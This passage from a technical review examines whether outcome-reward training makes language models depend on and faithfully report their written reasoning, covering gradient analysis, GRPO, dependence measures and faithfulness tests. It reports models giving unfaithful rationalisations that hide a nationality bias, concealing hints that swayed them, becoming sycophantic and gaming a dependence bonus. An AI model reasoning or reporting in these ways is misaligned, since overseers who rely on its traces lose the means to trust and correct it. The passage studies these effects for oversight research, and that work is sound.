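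They also altered numbers on either side of the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's traces. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before it and deleted the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after it and left the first part intact, the answer stayed the same in 95%. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Errors after the boundary could therefore still change the answer in more than a quarter of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the later text has little or no influence. The comparison also doesn't test whether later steps could correct the answer if the earlier ones were wrong.

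Probes and forced answers agree less for small models. Boppana and colleagues found that for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace while the probe improved. They suggest that a model forced to stop mid-calculation may give whatever answer its current line of reasoning makes plausible. For such models, cutting the trace short can make an answer look unsettled when the activations already predict it.

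## How outcome reward acts on the tokens of a trace

Cutting, probing and resampling measure a trace after training. During training, a token can affect a reward for the final answer only through what the model writes next. The mathematics of the policy gradient only partly supports the inference that such a reward will reinforce the steps that matter.

### The gradient for a trace and its answer

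Let π(z) be the probability that the model writes trace z for a given question, and V(z) the chance that it then answers correctly. V(z) is the prefix value of the complete trace. Summing over all possible traces gives the model's chance of success:

J = Σ π(z) V(z).

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, called the gradient and written ∇J. A change in the weights can affect both factors, so the product rule gives two parts:

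∇J = Σ V(z) ∇π(z) + Σ π(z) ∇V(z).

The first part of the gradient changes which traces the model writes, and the second changes how it answers after each trace. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) splits the gradient in the same way.

Suppose the model has the same chance of success, c, after every trace. The trace part is then c Σ ∇π(z). Since the probabilities of all traces always add up to 1, their gradients add up to 0, and the trace part vanishes. The model can still learn to answer better, but only through the answer part.

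Likewise, at any point in a trace, reward favours one possible next token over another only if the two lead to different prefix values.

Now suppose the model writes only two traces for an arrow puzzle. One lists the points on the path and leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the other restates the question and leads to it 30% of the time. A single number θ sets the odds, so that the model writes the first trace with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The trace part of the gradient is

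p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.3).

When the two traces are equally likely, this is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which pushes the model towards listing the points. If both traces succeeded equally often, it would be 0. The factor p(1 − p) also makes the push weak when the better trace is very rare or nearly certain. At p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, the product is only 0.006.

Summing over all traces is infeasible, so training estimates the gradient from a sample. The usual method also replaces V(z) with the reward for one sampled answer, 1 or 0. This gives the right gradient on average but adds noise, since a good trace sometimes precedes a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues remove this noise by instead using the probability that the model gives the reference answer after the trace. They prove that their estimate is never noisier than the usual one, provided that only one answer string counts as correct.

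### Imitation and the share of tokens that change

The imitation objective doesn't depend on whether a trace succeeds. If 80% of the examples use the first trace, the objective's gradient with respect to θ is 0.8 − p. When the model is equally likely to write either trace, the gradient is 0.3, whether the traces succeed 90% and 30% of the time or equally often. It reaches zero only when the model writes the first trace as often as the examples do. Imitation training likewise moves the probability of each token toward its frequency in the examples, regardless of the token's effect on the answer.

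*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares how reward training and imitation training change a model with 32 billion parameters. The team measured how much training had changed the next-token probabilities at each position in text written by the reward-trained model. One reward method left more than 83% of positions almost unchanged, and a more restrictive one left more than 98%. Imitation training changed many more positions.

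When the original model wrote the trace but a small fraction of its tokens were replaced with the reward-trained model's, accuracy rose towards that of the reward-trained model. When the reward-trained model wrote the trace, replacing a similarly small number of its tokens with the original model's removed the gain.

The positions where token probabilities barely changed mostly held numerals, operators and other parts of mathematical expressions. Common words and words related to reasoning were more frequent where the probabilities shifted. Numerals are often the load-bearing part of a calculation, but the original model usually predicted them confidently already, so reward had little to change.

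### Groups that give no signal

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of traces for the same question. It gives every token in a trace the same advantage, which is the trace's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight traces are right, each right one has an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65.

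If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero. The chance of this depends on how often the model solves the question:

| Success rate on the question | Chance that eight traces give no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 85% |

A question that the model solves only 2% of the time also gives no signal 85% of the time. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a training run on MATH problems in which 59% of steps produced groups that gave no signal. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late.

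Lack of signal doesn't explain all slow learning. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), questions that the model learned slowly contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for questions it learned normally. But more than a fifth of the slowly learned questions contributed to at least as many updates as the average for normally learned questions.

These groups help explain why many post-hoc traces would keep the form the model learned by imitation. If the model can reliably answer a question without a trace, it will usually get all eight answers right, and reward won't change the trace. The same is true of a load-bearing trace that nearly always works. If a model can't follow four arrows in one pass but writes out the four letters correctly 98% of the time, most groups give it no signal. The size of the signal depends on how often the model fails as well as on whether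 it needs the trace.

### How a shared reward can single out tokens

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain how training could distinguish "F" from "Let me trace the path" even though every token in a trace gets the same advantage. They compared the probability of each token before and after individual updates. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the advantage of their own trace, becoming less likely after a right answer or more likely after a wrong one. These reversals mostly stopped when the researchers trained only on right answers, so they must come from interactions between right and wrong traces.

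For a small update, the change in the log-probability of token j is approximately

Δ log p_j ≈ (η/N) Σ_k A_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩.

Here η is the step size, N is the number of tokens in the batch and A_k is the advantage of the trace that contains token k. The last factor measures how much making token k more likely also makes token j more likely. It is large mainly when j and k are the same word in similar contexts and the model was unsure of both. For two occurrences of "wait", part of this factor is (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k), which is 0.25 if each had a probability of 50% and 0.0001 if each had 99%.

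If a phrase appears in right and wrong traces alike, the pushes on it cancel. Cheng and colleagues express what remains as

S_u = Σ A_i (m_i − m̄),

where m_i measures how strongly trace i contains some feature u, and m̄ is the group's average. Apart from a constant factor, this is the covariance between the feature and the advantage. Take four traces for the arrow puzzle, two right and two wrong, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1:

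| Feature | In the right traces | In the wrong traces | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me trace the path" | both | both | 0 |
| F after A | both | neither | 2 |
| "carefully" | both | one | 1 |

"Carefully" gets half as much reinforcement as the crucial letter, F, even if it appeared in the right traces only by chance. Over many groups, such coincidences should average out, while the effect of F accumulates.

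Cheng and colleagues tested the idea by comparing training on right answers alone with ordinary GRPO. With right answers alone, much of the increase in probability went to template and formatting tokens. GRPO shifted it towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning. To measure a token's effect on the chance of success, they also had the model continue many times from just before and just after it. Tokens that training had made more likely raised that chance by more than tokens it had made less likely, in both right and wrong traces. The difference was only thousandths per token, and it shrank or reversed when a batch contained mostly right or mostly wrong answers.

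They then kept all traces for a question in the same update and balanced the numbers of right and wrong ones. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 49.1% to 50.8% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Better stability may account for much of the larger gain, since the 7-billion-parameter model's training had collapsed without these changes, while the smaller model was more stable. Parts of speech are also a rough guide to which tokens matter, because a conjunction can introduce a crucial step or an empty restatement. The continuation test is stronger evidence that reward tends to favour useful tokens.

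### Prefix value and the steps a model never gets wrong

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured prefix values along whole traces by having models finish each partial trace 128 times. It tested six models on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), leaving out problems that a model always solved. Depending on the model, 36–62% of the correct traces contained a sharp rise in prefix value, and 5–41% contained a sharp fall, usually from pursuing a bad idea. On one problem, the value rose when the model noticed a symmetry and again when it found the root of an equation.

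In up to 20% of correct traces, the value stayed near zero until it jumped late in the trace. Bachmann and colleagues attribute most of these jumps to guessing. Outcome reward would reinforce all the failed reasoning before a lucky guess, though over many samples the same reasoning would more often precede wrong answers.

They also warn that a stretch with a flat prefix value may still contain necessary work, such as a long multiplication that the model always gets right but can't skip. This matters for the hypothesis because a load-bearing step can receive very little gradient. Suppose a model that has written "H, A" writes F next 999 times in 1,000, and fails whenever it writes another letter. F is load-bearing, because deleting it would make the answer wrong. But the gradient on the choice between F and its alternatives is only about 0.999 × 0.001, or 0.001, compared with 0.15 in the earlier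 example.

Outcome reward therefore acts most strongly on choices that are both uncertain and consequential. Resampling a sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did, measures something similar. Deleting the sentence does not, because the answer can depend on a step whose form the model learned almost entirely by imitation.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, used a test closer to deletion to guide training. They replaced parts of traces for grade-school mathematics problems with padding tokens and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They classed 10.9% of the 13,737 parts as critical, while 3.5% made the answer more likely when replaced. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the critical parts as among those of low importance.

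Giving greater weight in the updates to more important parts of a trace raised accuracy by 0.8–1.1 percentage points in three small models, while giving more weight to unimportant parts lowered it by 0.3–1.8 points. Only one of the three gains was statistically significant at the end of training, and there was no gain on code. The small benefit suggests that ordinary training already does much to separate important parts from unimportant ones, although the test is imperfect. In one solution, the phrase about breaking the problem down step by step scored nearly four times as high as the final subtraction, perhaps because the padding confused the model.

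### Learning to follow arrows from reward alone

Reward can do more than choose between complete solutions that the model already writes. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies the arrow puzzle with two separate paths of n points each. The model writes points until it reaches the end of either path, and it gets a reward only if that path is the right one.

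They first prove that no fixed-depth transformer can solve this puzzle in a single pass at every length, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing out intermediate steps.

But the reward doesn't require an efficient trace. A model that moved back and forth along the right path for a very long time before reaching its end would get the same reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradient nevertheless trains a simplified one-layer transformer to go straight along the arrows. Training time grows only as n² for a given error rate, and the skill carries over to starting points farther from the end than any in training.

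This result depends on easy examples. The model learns if a fixed share of the training puzzles start within a few steps of the end. If every puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the path away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the model stays on the right path with probability 0.9 at each step, and that after any slip it has a 50% chance of success. Raising the per-step probability to 0.91 improves the chance of success by 1.5 percentage points on a four-step puzzle, but by less than 0.003 points on a 100-step puzzle. A correct first step barely changes the prefix value if the model is almost certain to slip later. The model can learn the single step from easy puzzles, and once it takes that step reliably, longer puzzles also give a usable signal.

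*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same pattern in a different task. Models trained on five-step problems soon earned nearly the maximum reward, while training only on much longer problems stalled.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to solve systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

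| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| Only 15 | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

In a simpler version with a single chain of variables, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the question, then calculated forwards. Training only on very easy problems did not work either.

The proof makes strong assumptions: the model already has a slight preference for following arrows forwards, it can write only points from the list, and training changes only its attention weights. Experiments with small transformers succeeded without several of these restrictions. But because the model in the proof can write only points, the result doesn't show what wording reward would favour in a model that can write anything.

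### How reward multiplies rare traces

In language models, the initial preference for the right kind of step usually comes from imitation. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show how imitation and reinforcement learning combine. Their task is to tell whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of 1s. A quarter of the training examples give a running answer after every bit, and the rest give only the final answer.

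The model learns this mixture by imitation. A quarter of the time, it writes a long response and answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses, with 50% accuracy, because training doesn't find a one-pass solution for strings this long. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%.

If the model always picks its most likely next token, it does no better than chance. A long response and a guess, right or wrong, can begin with the same token. After that token, the model gives stopping a probability of 60% and continuing 40%, so it stops. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping only when long responses make up more than one third of the examples.

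Reward solves the problem quickly. In the simplest version, the model trains repeatedly on its own correct responses. Long responses are always correct and guesses are correct half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long response. The share of long responses changes according to

p → 2p/(1 + p),

which takes it from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73%. One round is enough to pass the threshold. In the experiments, GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone also brought accuracy from chance to 100% after relatively few samples, whereas imitation alone failed even after about ten million examples. When reward training began too early, before the model had learned the steps well, responses sometimes grew longer without becoming correct.

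In this task, outcome reward greatly increased how often the model wrote the long, load-bearing trace, but the model learned the steps in that trace by imitating examples. *Sparse but Critical* likewise describes reward as mainly shifting probability among tokens that were already likely under the original model.

Reward training can also take a model beyond the examples it was fine-tuned on. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, where only 5% of the solutions included reasoning. Reward training soon brought it to the accuracy of a model trained with reasoning in every solution. In related runs, accuracy and trace length kept rising past that point, and the final traces no longer resembled the training examples.

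### When reward changes text that doesn't affect the answer

For a post-hoc trace, the trace part of the gradient is zero only on average, and only if the reward depends solely on the answer. This result also applies to one question at a time, while training uses the same weights for every question. Each of these conditions allows exceptions to the hypothesis.

Chance is the simplest reason a phrase can become common without improving accuracy. Suppose two phrases both lead to the right answer 60% of the time. If the model happens to succeed more often after the first in one batch, training makes that phrase more likely. Later batches may reverse the change, but the reward doesn't pull the model back to where it started, so one phrase can become dominant.

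Common training methods limit how far an update can change a token's probability, often to about 20% of its current value. A token at 5% can then rise only to 6%, but one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), this favours tokens that are already likely, even if the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting evidence on whether this effect explains why some models improved after training on random rewards. If the effect is real, it would strengthen habits learned from imitation rather than replace them.

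Rewards often depend on more than correctness. In their language-model experiments, both Ran-Milo and colleagues and Tsilivis and colleagues also rewarded the required output format, so a tag around the answer could earn reward without helping to find it. A length penalty directly discourages decorative text, as does a token limit, because a long digression can leave no room for the answer. Length affects training even without such rules, because the standard GRPO formula divides each trace's update by its length. A wrong trace of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong trace of 1,000 tokens does.

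Some developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. When a group gives no reward signal, only this penalty updates the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this on 190 problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts, and finds that the penalty dominated the updates. The penalty helps post-hoc traces keep their original form, as the hypothesis predicts, but it protects load-bearing traces too. It also isn't necessary for preserving most of a trace, since the method in *Sparse but Critical* left 83% of positions almost unchanged without such a penalty.

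A model can carry a habit from questions where it helps to questions where it doesn't. Developers often remove easy problems because they give no signal, so the model trains mainly on problems that need long traces. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue that the model then learns to write long traces for all problems. When they trained a model with 4 billion parameters, they kept moderately easy problems and gave them extra weight. The model's solutions became nearly half as long, with the same accuracy on the 2025 AIME. However, training also cut off responses at 16,000 tokens, and more than 15% reached that limit at first, so the limit probably caused some of the shortening.

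Even when the trace part of the gradient is zero, the answer part can change the trace, because the same weights produce both. This is probably why the model in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment came to favour a few kinds of filler, although they applied the update only to its answer tokens. Cheng and colleagues' formula suggests that such effects should be strongest on words that the model is unsure about and that occur in similar contexts elsewhere. If "wait" helps on hard problems, it may therefore become more common on easy ones, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

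### Steps that outlast their usefulness

The value of a step can also change during training. Suppose a model initially needs to write "H, A, F, M" to solve a puzzle, and reward raises the probability of those letters from 50% to 95%. The answer part of the gradient also improves what the model can do in one pass, until it finds M equally well without writing the letters. Traces with and without the letters now have the same prefix value, so reward stops raising the letters' probability. It doesn't lower it either, so the model goes on writing them 95% of the time.

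The letters have become vestigial reasoning, meaning steps that remain after losing their function. They are post-hoc, even though outcome reward made them common. This contradicts the simple hypothesis more directly than random drift does, because reward selected the steps for their usefulness and they persisted after they stopped being useful. Someone who examined only the finished model might conclude that the steps never mattered.

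A small length penalty would eventually remove the letters, but slowly. If the shorter trace earned 0.01 more, the gradient on θ would be 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0005, in favour of the shorter trace. That is roughly 300 times smaller than the gradient of 0.15 that first favoured the letters.

This can happen most easily on simple tasks, because the model can learn to do the whole computation in one pass. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), models trained with traces gave answers that barely depended on those traces on some tasks. Models trained without traces did about as well on the same tasks, with an average difference of about five percentage points. This fits vestigial reasoning, but it would also happen if the traces had never helped. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to save copies of a model throughout training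 and test whether each copy's answers depend on the same steps. If a computation is too deep for one pass, the model will still need the written steps however long training continues.

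## Whether outcome training makes models rely on their traces

Outcome reward has no consistent effect on a trace that the answer doesn't need, so after training a model could rely on its trace more, less or about as much as before. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tested this by tracking two measures while small models trained on 40 tasks.

### Two measures of a trace

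The first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), builds on early answering. Suppose a model writes a trace of T tokens and then gives an answer. Let p_k be the probability of that same answer if the model has to answer after only the first k tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. A CIR near 0 means that the model would have given the same answer wherever the trace stopped.

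CIR also depends on how likely a guess is to be right. Suppose p_k stays at chance for the first half of a trace and is 1 for the second half. With many possible answers, chance is about 0, and CIR is 0.5. In the arrow puzzle, where the choice is between M and D, chance is 0.5, and CIR is only 0.16. The researchers preferred tasks with more than two possible answers, which limits this problem, but a low CIR still doesn't prove that a trace is useless.

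The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), involves another model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

Here t′ is the trace without its answer and ŷ is GPT-4o-mini's answer. SR penalises traces that refer back to the question. For example, "Swap the first two rows" may describe exactly what the model did, but a reader who can't see the matrix can't carry it out.

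CIR measures dependence, while SR measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. Neither measures faithfulness.

### Results on 40 tasks

The researchers used three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B. All four could follow instructions but had not been trained with rewards for reasoning. The tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles such as rotating a matrix, counting letters and solving small sudokus. For each task, the researchers trained the models with GRPO on 20,000 examples, allowing up to 1,024 tokens for the trace.

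For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, though they also rose on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. On those problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

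The more the model used its trace on a task before training, the more it tended to use it afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR).

The traces changed differently on each task. On geometry problems, the model came to write out slopes, line equations and intersections. On matrix problems, its accuracy improved while its traces shrank to vague plans. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions. This doesn't fit the idea that unneeded traces keep the form the model learned by imitation. Perhaps a trace that doesn't help can still introduce a mistake or run into the token limit, so shorter ones get more reward.

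As a control, the researchers trained the same models to answer immediately. These models did about as well as the models with traces on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, but scored 18 percentage points lower on the other tasks. So models mostly kept relying on their traces where the traces improved their answers, as the hypothesis predicts.

### What a few worked examples change

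A model may depend little on its trace after training even on a task where a trace could have helped. The researchers picked eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended close to zero. This time, they had the model imitate some traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out, before reward training.

| Traces imitated first | CIR after reward training | SR after reward training |
|---|---|---|
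| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples but reached roughly 50–63% with larger numbers of them. The model had apparently come to answer directly because its own traces contained few useful steps for reward to strengthen. Once it had learned such steps by imitation, reward training made it rely on them more. Tsilivis and colleagues found that imitation and reward training played the same roles in their odd-or-even task.

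### Other comparisons before and after training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, measured how much models rely on their traces when they write an assessment of a picture and then score its quality. They replaced each trace with either the model's trace for a different picture or filler. The table shows how well the resulting scores matched people's ratings of the original picture, where 1 is perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 is none.

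| Model | Own trace | Trace for another picture | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before reward training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7B, after | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 32B, before | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, after | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Before training, the wrong trace ruined the scores. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly ignored it, and the 32-billion-parameter model followed it less. But filler did almost no harm even before training, so the untrained models were following traces they didn't need. Training also made the traces more useful, even though the models depended on them less. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model used the trained model's traces, its agreement with people rose from 0.60 to 0.88. This task probably involves little serial computation, since the model can see the picture when it gives its score.

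*Do models say what they learn?* measured both dependence and faithfulness. The researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for approving every Canadian loan applicant and rejecting every American one, and it learned to do so 99.5% of the time. The model never gave nationality as a reason in its traces, so they were not faithful. Instead, it described the same $1,090 shortfall as minor for a Canadian and a serious risk for an American.

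To test whether decisions depended on the traces, the researchers kept each trace, switched the nationality in the prompt and asked for the decision again. About 85% of decisions stayed the same, so the traces were load-bearing. However, a trace that ends by calling the applicant "likely to repay the loan on time" almost states the decision. When the model could add to the trace before deciding, 75% of decisions stayed the same. When the researchers also deleted the second half of the trace, only 37% stayed the same.

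One commenter compared the trace to a cache, suggesting that the model decides from a single word in the prompt, writes text that fits the decision, and then reads the decision back from that text because this is easier than finding the word again. The commenter expected this dependence to fade with longer training, which the study did not test. Either way, outcome reward changed the content of the trace, even though the model did not need the trace to compute its answer.

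The study also tried other criteria, such as age and education. After training, traces usually cited a criterion more often if citing it had tended to accompany correct decisions before training, and less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues' covariance formula would predict this, but the changes were modest.

Tests with hints measure only faithfulness. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that outcome training at first made a model more likely to acknowledge hints it had used, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first trained a model by imitation to admit when a cue in the prompt had influenced it. Here too, outcome training strengthened a habit the model had learned by imitation. Afterwards, the model disclosed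 such cues 94% of the time, compared with roughly a tenth of the time for a model that had skipped the imitation stage.

The largest reported fall in faithfulness comes from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which uses a measure that combines two conditions. The researchers planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's trace. They counted the model as faithful if it both departed from its original reasoning or answer and explained every change of position.

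| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59% | 66% |
| Imitation | 60% | 61% |
| Outcome reward | 59% | not tested |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 46% | 51% |

Adding outcome reward after imitation lowered the score by 14 and 10 points, but outcome reward alone left MiMo-7B's score almost unchanged. The score could fall because a model relies less on its trace, or because it has become better at recovering from errors. In the arrow puzzle, a model that reads a planted "A leads to J" and continues with "F, M" has corrected the mistake without mentioning it, and it counts as unfaithful. Under the formula, a model that openly rejects the planted step and returns to its original answer also fails, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Most failures in the main test of 12 models were unexplained changes of position.

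### Traces written from a known answer

Many datasets contain questions and good answers but no reasoning, so developers ask a model to write a trace that connects them. Such a trace is post-hoc because the model writing it has already seen the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that a student model trained on these traces has to write its own without seeing the answer.

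This hardly matters for the arrow puzzle, because a model that already has the answer, M, may still write "H, A, F, M", and a student that copies those letters learns the same lookups. It matters more when finding the answer takes search. A model working on a hard proof might try three approaches, and its trace would show how it detected that the first two had failed. A model that already has the end of the proof can go straight to the third approach, so a student trained on its trace learns nothing about how to choose between approaches.

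Peng and colleagues measure how strongly the answer guides the writing of a trace by averaging, over all its tokens,

H(next token | question, trace so far) − H(next token | question, answer, trace so far).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is large when seeing the answer makes each next token much easier to predict. On a normalised scale, ordinary backward traces scored 47.5. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer, the trace contained slightly fewer of the answer's words, but the score rose to 52.5. The score fell to 33.3 when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as planning, inference and checking, and then filled it in.

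Training on ordinary backward traces cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 70% to 33%. With the best version of the outline method, accuracy fell only to 44%. Peng and colleagues conclude that backward traces teach a confident style that fails on unfamiliar problems. But the training questions came from a general chatbot site and included little competition mathematics. Also, no model in this comparison was trained on traces that had produced the answer.

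A smaller test on open-ended questions did include such traces:

| Source of the training traces | Score on ArenaHard |
|---|---|
| Found the answer | 45.2 |
| Found the answer, best of three attempts | 46.7 |
| Written from a known answer | 44.0 |
| Written from a known answer, with an outline | 48.2 |
| The same, by a model trained to write outlines | 55.1 |

Ordinary backward traces did only one to three points worse than forward ones. Backward traces with outlines did better, even though their author could also see the answer. So how the author develops the steps may matter more than whether the author knew the answer.

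None of these tests measured whether the students relied on their own traces, but the experiment with o3-mini suggests that they can. Because o3-mini reasons privately before it writes a response, it had probably settled on each answer before it wrote the explanations the researchers used as examples. If so, a smaller model learned to write load-bearing traces from traces that were post-hoc for o3-mini.

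### Rewarding dependence directly

Developers can also add a measure of dependence to the reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tested this by giving each trace a bonus equal to its CIR or its SR. Either bonus raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations. SR also rose under a stricter version that removed restatements of the question, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question into its trace.

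CIR and accuracy rose together after imitation, but the bonus raised CIR without changing accuracy, which makes it doubtful that the traces were contributing more useful computation. A model can earn a CIR bonus without computing anything more in its trace, for example by getting worse at answering from a truncated trace.

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such behaviour in Gemma 3 4B. Adding a CIR bonus to the outcome reward cut the average trace from 1,890 tokens to 316, and only 30% of the resulting traces explicitly derived the answer. Another bonus, given when a mistake planted in the trace changed the model's answer, reduced the share of traces with signs of self-correction from 18% to 12%. A model that doesn't check its work is easier to mislead, so it scores as more dependent on its trace. The earlier study had found that a CIR bonus made traces more concrete,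 so the effect seems to vary with the model, the tasks or the details of the reward.

CRoS, their alternative, shuffles the lines of a trace instead of deleting or altering them:

F = ℓ(s) − average of ℓ(shuffled s).

Here s is the trace and ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's original answer. Among the correct traces for a question, those with a higher F get a larger reward. A frozen copy of the model from before training calculates ℓ, so the model has to raise its score by writing traces in which the order matters, rather than by making its own final step follow the trace more closely. But using a frozen copy also means the score doesn't show whether the trained model uses its trace.

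Traces that contain the same computation can also get different scores. If each line contains one letter (H, A, F, M), shuffling hides which letter comes last. If the lines are "C leads to H", "H leads to A" and so on, a reader can still work out after shuffling that the path ends at M.

The researchers trained the model on two tasks and tested its accuracy on five others. They also tested how often it went along with a hint (sycophancy) and whether it acknowledged hints that had changed its answer.

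| Reward | Accuracy on new tasks | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Outcome only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Outcome and CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome and planted mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Outcome and CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

The accuracy gain from CRoS is some evidence of better reasoning, although five points is only 25 of the 500 test problems. CRoS also made the model acknowledge a larger share of the hints that swayed it, but hints swayed it more often. Multiplying the rates suggests that the model followed a hint without acknowledging it about 14% of the time, compared with 11% after outcome reward alone. Yu and colleagues suspect that relying more on the trace makes a model more vulnerable to whatever enters the trace, including bad suggestions.

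Higher dependence on the trace is therefore only weak evidence that the model does more computation in it. A better test would compare the model with one trained to answer directly, on problems that need more serial steps than a single forward pass allows. If training has increased the useful computation in the trace, the model's advantage over direct answers should grow. If training has only made the final answer follow the trace more closely, the model will follow altered traces more often without solving more problems.

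### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and many used short tasks. Developers train the most capable current systems on harder problems, after first training them to imitate far more good reasoning, and both differences favour load-bearing traces. When Jia and Mu altered single steps in traces, the task's difficulty for the model accounted for 98.8% of the variation they could explain in whether the change carried through, and the kind of alteration accounted for 0.8%. But the strongest models can do much more in a single pass, so many tasks that are hard for a 3-billion-parameter model are easy for them, which makes load-bearing traces less likely.

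*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) provides some direct evidence on larger systems. Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the answer changed in 74–88% of cases on five of six tasks. For GPT-5.4, it changed in 0.1% of cases when judging whether a film review was positive and in 9% on grade-school mathematics. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models' answers depend on the written steps.

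This conclusion is too strong. The study compares different models, not the same model before and after training, and its labels for which ones had such training are partly guesswork. For example, it classifies the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4 as lacking such training because of how the model behaved in the test, which is circular. It also counts two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, as trained by reinforcement learning, although they learned by imitating the full R1. Deleting a sentence changed their answers on mathematics more than 90% of the time, so they are better evidence that imitation alone can produce load-bearing steps.

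The figures for o4-mini are also suspicious. With only one sentence of its reasoning about a film review, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time, although guessing between positive and negative would match it about half the time. Many of its replies probably contained no recognisable answer, which would also exaggerate the effect of deleting a sentence.

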